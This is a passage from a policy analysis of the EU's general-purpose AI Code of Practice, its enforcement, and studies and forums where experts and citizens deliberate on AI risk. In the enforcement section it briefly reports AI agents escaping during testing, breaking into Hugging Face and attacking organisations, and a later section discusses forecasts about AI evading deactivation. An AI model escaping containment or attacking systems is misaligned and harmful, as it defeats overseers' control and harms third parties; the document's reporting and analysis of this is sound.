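Participants had little time. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and comments closed two weeks later. The second followed in December. The third was due in mid-February but came out on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to respond. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, more than two months late but before the duties applied. The process took 283 days from the opening meeting, about a third of the average for a negotiated rule in the United States.

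Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chairs had clearly struggled to keep up with "an insane schedule". He still thought the feedback was working reasonably well, because each draft was more specific and corrected demands that had been too heavy or too light. But the chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they might have left a passage unchanged simply because they had not reached it yet, so a participant whose comment had no effect couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it.

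Model providers could also reach the chairs through separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised to give all participants high-level minutes.

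### What the safety chapter requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and explains which levels of risk it will accept. It also has to estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It sends the AI Office a report on this work and an unredacted copy of the framework.

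The signatory must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. As in California, though, the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### The fight over external evaluation

A company that tests its own model has an incentive to find it safe, so safety researchers wanted outsiders to test it as well. All the drafts called for some outside assessment, and the disagreement was over how compulsory it should be. Brundage approved of the second draft allowing assessors who were not EU citizens, which mattered because much of the expertise was in the United States and Britain.

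The third draft asked companies releasing models with systemic risk to have independent experts evaluate those models, as the British technology trade association techUK (2025) told its members. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* lists "burdensome" external risk assessments among industry bodies' main complaints, along with the provisions on copyright and transparency.

Industry lobbyists wanted the code to make external assessment optional. Under their proposal, the code would have encouraged it before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified outsiders. They had a reasonable legal argument, since the Act requires evaluation but mentions external testing only as one way to do it.

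The final text requires signatories to get external evaluation unless their model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or reasonable efforts to find evaluators have failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Two of the lobbyists' three conditions survived in some form, but as exceptions to a requirement rather than preconditions for a suggestion. The other condition was dropped, so a company can't refuse external evaluators on the grounds that its own staff are good enough.

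That is a compromise, somewhat closer to what safety researchers wanted. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed it as an answer to longstanding concerns. Under the code, evaluators also need adequate access, which can include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code does not settle how much access is adequate in a given case or how much time evaluators should get, and companies have usually limited both.

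### Which risks count as systemic

The argument over the list of risks divided supporters of regulation. AI safety researchers cared most about catastrophes, while civil rights groups wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination. Earlier drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft did not. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns on digital rights, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights, and that the Act gives bias and loss of privacy as examples.

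In the final code, every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also consider a wider set of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any that are systemic. So a company could still decide that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, but it does not have to.

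*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls this a compromise but notes that the four risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns. Civil rights groups plainly got less of what they wanted. A short list suited safety researchers, who wanted companies to concentrate on the gravest dangers, and it also spared companies some work. Janet Haven had raised a similar disagreement at the Senate's eighth forum. Giving "civil society" a set number of seats would not resolve this disagreement, because the people in those seats may want different rules.

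### Complaints about access and burden

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, complained that the provider workshops gave large technology companies privileged access to the chairs, while civil society groups could take part only in much more limited ways. Companies had already gained a considerable advantage in the online privacy talks from having more staff and time, and here the official procedure added to that advantage.

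The drafters did need to hear from the companies, which know far more than anyone else about how they test unreleased models. Fuller minutes would have let other participants challenge what the companies told the chairs. The workshops' effect on the text is also hard to trace. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that outsiders might have used to measure compliance, and told participants not to expect them back. Companies may have asked for the indicators to be removed, but the requirement for external evaluation survived despite their clear opposition.

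The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), whose leaders had criticised the closed Senate forums, took part in three of the working groups. In its comments on the third draft, CAIDP warned that the requirements were moving away from the spirit of the Act. It thought companies would have to tell the public little more than their contact details.

Companies complained that the code went beyond the law. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This is partly true, because a company that refuses the voluntary code must still comply with the law and will probably face more questions about how it does so. Companies faced no such pressure to adopt NTIA's codes.

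The Commission described the code in whichever way suited it at the time. It stressed that independent experts had written the drafts, but IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that when the final version appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". The first description is more accurate. Participants never voted on the text, so they had no veto over it and no obligation to defend it.

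The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Most of their statement concerned what the Commission had to do next. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Duties that are reasonable for Google could overwhelm a small developer whose model is far from the frontier. The chairs asked the Commission to narrow the category, but could not require it to.

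They also wanted a regular review of the code, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. None was a major Chinese developer, so the code has done little to reassure opponents who worry that only Western companies will accept limits.

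Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta remains subject to the Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Because the code was divided into chapters, it secured a safety commitment from a company that would probably have rejected the whole package. Warnock's printed dissents had worked in a similar way.

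Signing the code is weak evidence that a company changed its mind, because companies that didn't sign would have the same duties without an agreed way to meet them. Still, Google and OpenAI accepted external evaluation in Europe less than a year after the veto of California's SB 1047, which both had opposed. Once OpenAI had to prepare for the code anyway, it had good reason to ask California to accept the same work.

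### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's supervision in that period as very cooperative. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account of how its safety practices matched the code as the grace period ended.

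On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later it used these powers to demand information from developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked how companies protect their models from theft and how much access they give external evaluators, a point the code had left vague. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

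By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission asked both companies for more details in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, although officially it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

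These cases may depend on how far the Act's exemption for research extends, which the code could not settle. Both companies' models escaped during testing, so lawyers question how far the Commission's powers reach. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The code supports a broad view of that duty, because its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and a court might well decide that the exemption takes precedence.

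The AI Office may also lack the staff for such cases. Its safety unit had about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), but the chairs had wanted 100. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, mainly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, so opponents of regulation won delays elsewhere in the Act but not for the frontier developers that had helped shape the code.

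### How far the disagreement narrowed

The drafting narrowed some disputes. Companies and safety researchers first argued over whether to require outside testing of frontier models, and in Europe they now argue more about what the testers should be allowed to see. An evaluator and a company can test whether different levels of access are enough to detect a dangerous ability.

The code made less progress on how safe a model has to be. It requires each company to state its safety criteria and apply them before release, so the AI Office has something to check, but it sets no common limit on risk. The drafters probably could not have agreed on one with the companies in nine months. Leaving it out made the code easier to sign and postponed the hardest argument until the AI Office has to decide whether a particular company's criteria are good enough.

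In November 2026 the Future Society, two other safety groups and researchers including Stuart Russell called on EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports their argument that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. They asked for more enforcement of the text rather than a different text, which suggests that they at least think it is worth defending. Nobody seems to have measured whether participants trusted each other more after the drafting.

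The Act also provides for a permanent Advisory Forum, where the two sides can continue the argument. That November its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch, to represent non-commercial ones. Her organisation had criticised the code's third draft for neglecting fundamental rights.

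## Direct exchanges between experts who disagree about AI risk

Researchers and universities have also brought the camps together to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. Unlike the consultation on the EU's code, these exchanges involved no rule to write and no vote. They also allowed more time than the Senate's eighth forum, which gave each guest thirty seconds to state a probability of doom. They test whether opponents would move closer if they had enough time and understood each other properly.

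### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The most thorough exchange was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. It grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert estimated a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead, estimated 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some critics suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk.

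The Forecasting Research Institute ran the follow-up in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

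Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising.

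The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 percent to 20, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Even these changes overstate the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk.

In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group described them itself, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Most participants said they were satisfied with the opposing group, although three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Nobody had asked participants about their views of each other beforehand, so the survey can't show whether they came to like or trust each other more.

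### How much one question can explain

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will know the answer and almost agree.

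The best question the participants found was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. In a typical pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases) began with estimates of 0.2 and 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If it is no, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

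Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22.2 percent chance of a yes. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The expected gap is only one point smaller than before, a reduction of about 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and get 5.35 percent. Even this narrowing depends on Blake doubting that the answer will be yes. On Yael's own forecast, the expected gap doesn't shrink at all, because people who can predict which way new evidence will change their forecasts should already have changed them.

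Other questions were even less useful. The table shows each group's median forecasts, in percent, including the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25 | 25 / 23 | 1 | 1 / 0.1 |
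| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20 | 6 / 32 | 3 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5 percent or more | 30 | 28 / 17 | 5 | 1 / 0.02 |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80 | 21 / 21 | 10 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10 | 20 / 24 | 20 | 0.12 / 0.1 |

The row on testing doesn't show that participants thought testing was useless. A government might require testing after AI had become more dangerous, and the increased danger could offset the benefit of testing.

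The second and third rows show that, among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people who already shared its reasoning would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6 percent and the sceptics' would not change. If a convener invites only experts whom one camp trusts, the other camp will probably ignore them.

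### What has happened since

Most of the questions are not due for an answer until 2030, but AI seems to have already settled the one on mathematics. It has solved many open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030, and the concerned group had thought it even less likely than the sceptics did. Neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much, so the surprise has probably done little to bring them together.

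The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't settle the METR question, because that question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. The break-in is more relevant to the question of whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after "power-seeking behavior" such as hacking on its own initiative. The answer to that question depends on what OpenAI did with the system afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that participants may have pictured different events when forecasting. A concerned participant might have imagined an AI resisting a government, while a sceptic might have imagined something that only technically met the criteria.

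### Different timetables

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450.

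These dates reflected different habits of reasoning. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither side gained much new evidence for choosing between them in eight weeks of discussion.

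People who doubt that AI will soon destroy humanity don't necessarily oppose regulating it. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. The project therefore shows how hard it is to change estimates of risk, but provides much less evidence about whether people with different estimates could agree on a law.

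### Hundreds of podcast interviews

The result of such a small study could depend on who took part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) covers a much larger group. It uses transcripts of the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, so it could include disagreements between guests who had never met.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their answers. Each premise was classified as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. For these, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements.

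| Type of premise | Share of premises (percent) | Share of root disagreements (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29 | 40 |
| Forecasts | 11 | 26 |
| Current facts | 39 | 19 |
| Values | 17 | 11 |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, are typical of experts who disagree about AI risk. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a serious failure would leave no second chance. In the debate over jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

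Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make value disagreements look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues tried to correct for this by having the models infer missing premises. Two human reviewers checked how well the models had extracted 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements.

The guests' conclusions were about risk, which is a larger limitation for anyone planning talks on regulation. Values probably matter more in disputes over laws, as the Politico poll on slowing down AI suggests.

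### Common ground between two rival forecasts

Two widely read publications from April 2025 came to represent opposite views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, predicted that AI would take over AI research and then improve extremely fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would spread gradually, like electricity.

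That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise, it did not find them. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a joint statement, which authors from both sides rewrote until it represented their views. It appeared that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

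They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and that most existing tests of AI would soon become too easy. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. Both sides thought that alignment was unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems.

They proposed that governments require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They also called for independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training, and for better protection of whistleblowers and outside researchers. California's SB 53, enacted six weeks earlier, did not require audits.

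They still disagreed about what would happen once AI could do AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* presents this as the biggest disagreement, since Kokotajlo's group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most other obstacles as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan think real-world testing and adoption will keep progress slow, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But they had conceded, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk magazine version, that self-improving AI would make it more likely that "our whole thesis might be wrong". Evidence about self-improvement could therefore help resolve the disagreement, though it may come too late to write careful rules.

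Since then, Kokotajlo's group has become more alarmed. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, it predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, which bears directly on the crux. Two months before the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, had explained why a middle ground was hard to find. They are expanding their argument into a book due in 2027.

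All the authors predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within about a year of that prediction, AI was already doing so, at least in mathematics, so a convener shouldn't assume that a forecast is reliable just because both sides accept it.

### Three camps at Harvard

Neither forecast reflects the views of people who worry mainly about harms that AI is already causing. A week before the joint statement, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosted *AI Triad*, a one-hour public discussion that included them. Jonathan Zittrain moderated, and the speakers were Jason Crawford, an "accelerationist" who runs an institute that promotes technological progress; Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; and Amba Kak of AI Now.

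Alma Mater's *AI Triad*, a student-run account of the event, reports that Crawford thought AI might bring economic growth of 20 percent a year. McGrail agreed with much of this but argued that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe justified precautions. He wanted transparency, outside audits and testing before release, but not heavy regulation yet. Kak objected to letting a few giant companies decide the direction of AI research, and doubted that wider access to their models would distribute the gains fairly.

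McGrail shared Kak's concern about concentrated power and suggested enforcing competition law against some AI deals. Safety advocates and critics of present harms, who had competed for attention at the Senate forum and over the EU's list of risks, might therefore ally on this issue. Crawford's camp would be harder to bring in, at least if the remedy involved breaking up companies. The participants had only an hour and no joint text to write, so they could not test how far they agreed.

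### Advice from unofficial diplomacy

Diplomats have long relied on private meetings between people who know their governments' thinking but don't officially represent them, a practice called track II diplomacy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on this practice to advise organisers of talks between American and Chinese AI experts.

They recommend funding that neither side sees as partisan. Open Philanthropy's project would have struggled to meet this standard in a dispute over regulation, because Open Philanthropy is a major funder of AI safety work and its staff had helped choose one of the groups. Safety advocates would have a similar objection to money from an AI company. The charitable foundation that funded the Pew forum on GM crops is a better model, although those talks failed despite the neutral funding.

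Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to keep confidential who said what, and perhaps who attended. People can then explore a concession without their employers or allies hearing about it. Organisers can still publish a summary afterwards, so that each side knows the other is worried too. Confidentiality makes the meetings less credible to outsiders, as critics of the closed Senate forums complained. Announcing some of the participants' names partly solves this.

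Repeated meetings build stronger relationships, but inviting the same people each time means fewer people form them. Guest and colleagues leave it to the organiser to decide how to balance the two. They also suggest making sure participants know the limits of each other's influence. For example, a company scientist may sincerely support audits while the company lobbies against them, and other participants should not take that as betrayal.

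The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, follow much the same approach. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But most participants already took catastrophic risk seriously, so the meetings addressed divisions between countries more than disagreement about risk. Organisers of a similar dialogue about domestic regulation would have to invite people who think such risk is exaggerated.

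### Whether clarity is enough

Each side in Washington accuses the other of holding beliefs that serve its financial interests. If both accusations are right, even excellent discussion will clarify experts' positions without persuading anyone. Adversarial collaboration outside AI offers only modest encouragement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars asked said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said the answer was complicated.

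However, the superforecasters hardly changed their views either, and they had no obvious financial stake in AI, so people can apparently disagree this stubbornly without a financial motive. Social pressure may still matter, since the concerned participants came largely through a network that takes AI risk seriously, and Rosenberg and colleagues list social incentives among the possible causes. The objection applies most strongly to investors and company executives, who mostly did not take part in these exchanges. Nobody has yet tested whether eight weeks of discussion would change their minds.

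A more promising reply is that opponents can support the same policies without persuading each other. The joint statement is good evidence for this, because its authors endorsed audits while keeping incompatible forecasts. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise aims to turn polarised arguments into work on concrete strategies, starting from needs such as stability between rival powers.

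The forecasters who wrote the joint statement came from two rival groups and favoured audits, but they would not have to pay for them. California's trade groups had opposed audits throughout, and the forecasters' agreement would not have made audits cheaper. The agreement also left out the measures that would cost companies most, such as a long delay in developing superintelligence. An exchange of this kind could give legislators a list of measures that don't depend on who is right about extinction, but they would still have to bargain with the companies over the cost.

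## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

In deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, safety advocates and opponents of regulation make their cases to randomly selected members of the public, most of whom belong to neither camp. These forums don't need to persuade experts or company lobbyists. Experts who spent weeks discussing AI risk barely changed their estimates, and a lobbyist usually has no authority to change position.

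### How the two designs work

A deliberative poll begins like an ordinary opinion poll, with a survey of a random sample that resembles the population. Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in small groups with a neutral moderator, and agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. Finally, they privately answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys but doesn't take part in the deliberation, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, stress that participants don't have to reach a group decision.

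A citizens' assembly has to produce joint recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers draw names at random, then hold a second lottery among those people, balanced by characteristics such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. Members usually meet over several weekends. An assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia had about 160 of them. Recommendations give a government more to act on than the survey results from a deliberative poll, but members have to settle them in front of one another, so they may feel more pressure to go along with the majority.

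Advocates on both sides do their hardest work before the public arrives. An advisory committee with members from different sides checks the briefing for balance and accuracy, so each camp has to accept a document that makes its opponents' case well. This should be possible for AI, since the forecasters who spent eight weeks looking for the cruxes of their disagreement could describe each other's best arguments accurately. The advocates then answer participants' questions beside a rival who can correct them. Opponents of regulation who would prefer no forum still have a reason to take part, because otherwise someone else will write their side of the briefing.

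### America in One Room

The best evidence on whether deliberation reduces polarisation comes from a weekend in September 2019, when Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to a hotel in Dallas. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. All but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home.

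Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. On each of these, most Republicans were on one side of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) and most Democrats were on the other, with at least 15 percent of each party at the extreme end of its side. The table shows average scores on five of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
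|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, Fishkin and colleagues found a significant reduction in polarisation compared with the control group. That count includes one proposal on which Republicans crossed to the Democrats' side but the gap did not shrink significantly. One party usually moved more than the other. The gap on immigration narrowed mainly because Republicans moved, and the gap on the economy mainly because Democrats lost enthusiasm for expensive proposals. The gap on the Green New Deal widened slightly.

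Participants also rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. These are large improvements for one weekend, though people still rated their own party at 66 or higher.

Participants with the most extreme views on the issues showed the largest improvement in how they rated the other party. Republicans who had given an extreme answer on at least 16 of the 26 proposals rated Democrats 24 points higher afterwards. This group had only ten people, and their rating had started at 5, so it could hardly fall. Still, the result is some reason to invite people with strong opinions instead of screening them out, as the Pew forum on GM crops did.

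### What remained a year later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. Participants had largely returned to their earlier policy positions, and the long-term effect on their views, compared with the control group, seemed to have disappeared. It is less clear how long the warmer feelings lasted.

Although the Dallas participants' policy views were nearly unchanged, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among them shortly before the 2020 presidential election, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which they say led participants to pay more attention to the campaign and connect their votes to their views.

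Opponents of AI regulation, many of whom are Republicans, may suspect from that 28-point lead that deliberation favours the left. The policy results only partly support this, because participants moved left on four of the five subjects, but their move to the right on the economy was one of the largest. The subject and the proposals seem to matter a good deal, so it is all the more important that opponents have a say in choosing them.

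If the aim is to advise a government, it matters less that participants' policy views fade. Legislators can treat the second survey as what the public would think after hearing both sides, and use it before the participants forget the arguments. But one weekend probably won't permanently change how a few hundred people think about a subject, let alone the millions who didn't take part.

### Why discussion sometimes drives people apart

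The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they usually end up further in the direction they already leaned. He calls this the law of group polarization. Group members hear many more arguments for their side than against it. They also compare themselves with the others and shift their views to keep the others' approval.

Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes both causes. The briefing and the expert panels supply arguments from each side, random assignment mixes the groups, and the private questionnaire means nobody has to reveal a final opinion to the group. Sunstein and Fishkin can both be right, since they describe different kinds of group. Safety researchers who mostly talk to one another, or investors who do the same, fit Sunstein's description well. So did many of the open meetings in GM Nation?, which attracted people who already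 opposed GM crops.

The wider evidence on deliberation is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers that split about evenly between those reporting more polarisation and those reporting less. The paper also analyses transcripts from a 2021 online event in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and climate reforms. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. That could be persuasion or conformity. Support backed by examples and anecdotes was associated with larger shifts, which favours persuasion, while new ideas made no measurable difference. These correlations can't settle the question, but an advocate preparing for a panel would do well to bring concrete cases.

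### Deliberations on AI

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll on AI agents. The companies listed as involved included Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if an agent protected their privacy or had to ask permission before finalising an action. Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the findings but did not promise specific product changes.

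Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing, which gives some protection against bias in the companies' favor. This is a much weaker safeguard than requiring safety advocates and opponents of regulation to agree on a text. The subject was also how companies should design agents, not what the law should require of them.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation held a month earlier on Colorado's AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The deliberation had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado sample could reveal only large differences of opinion.

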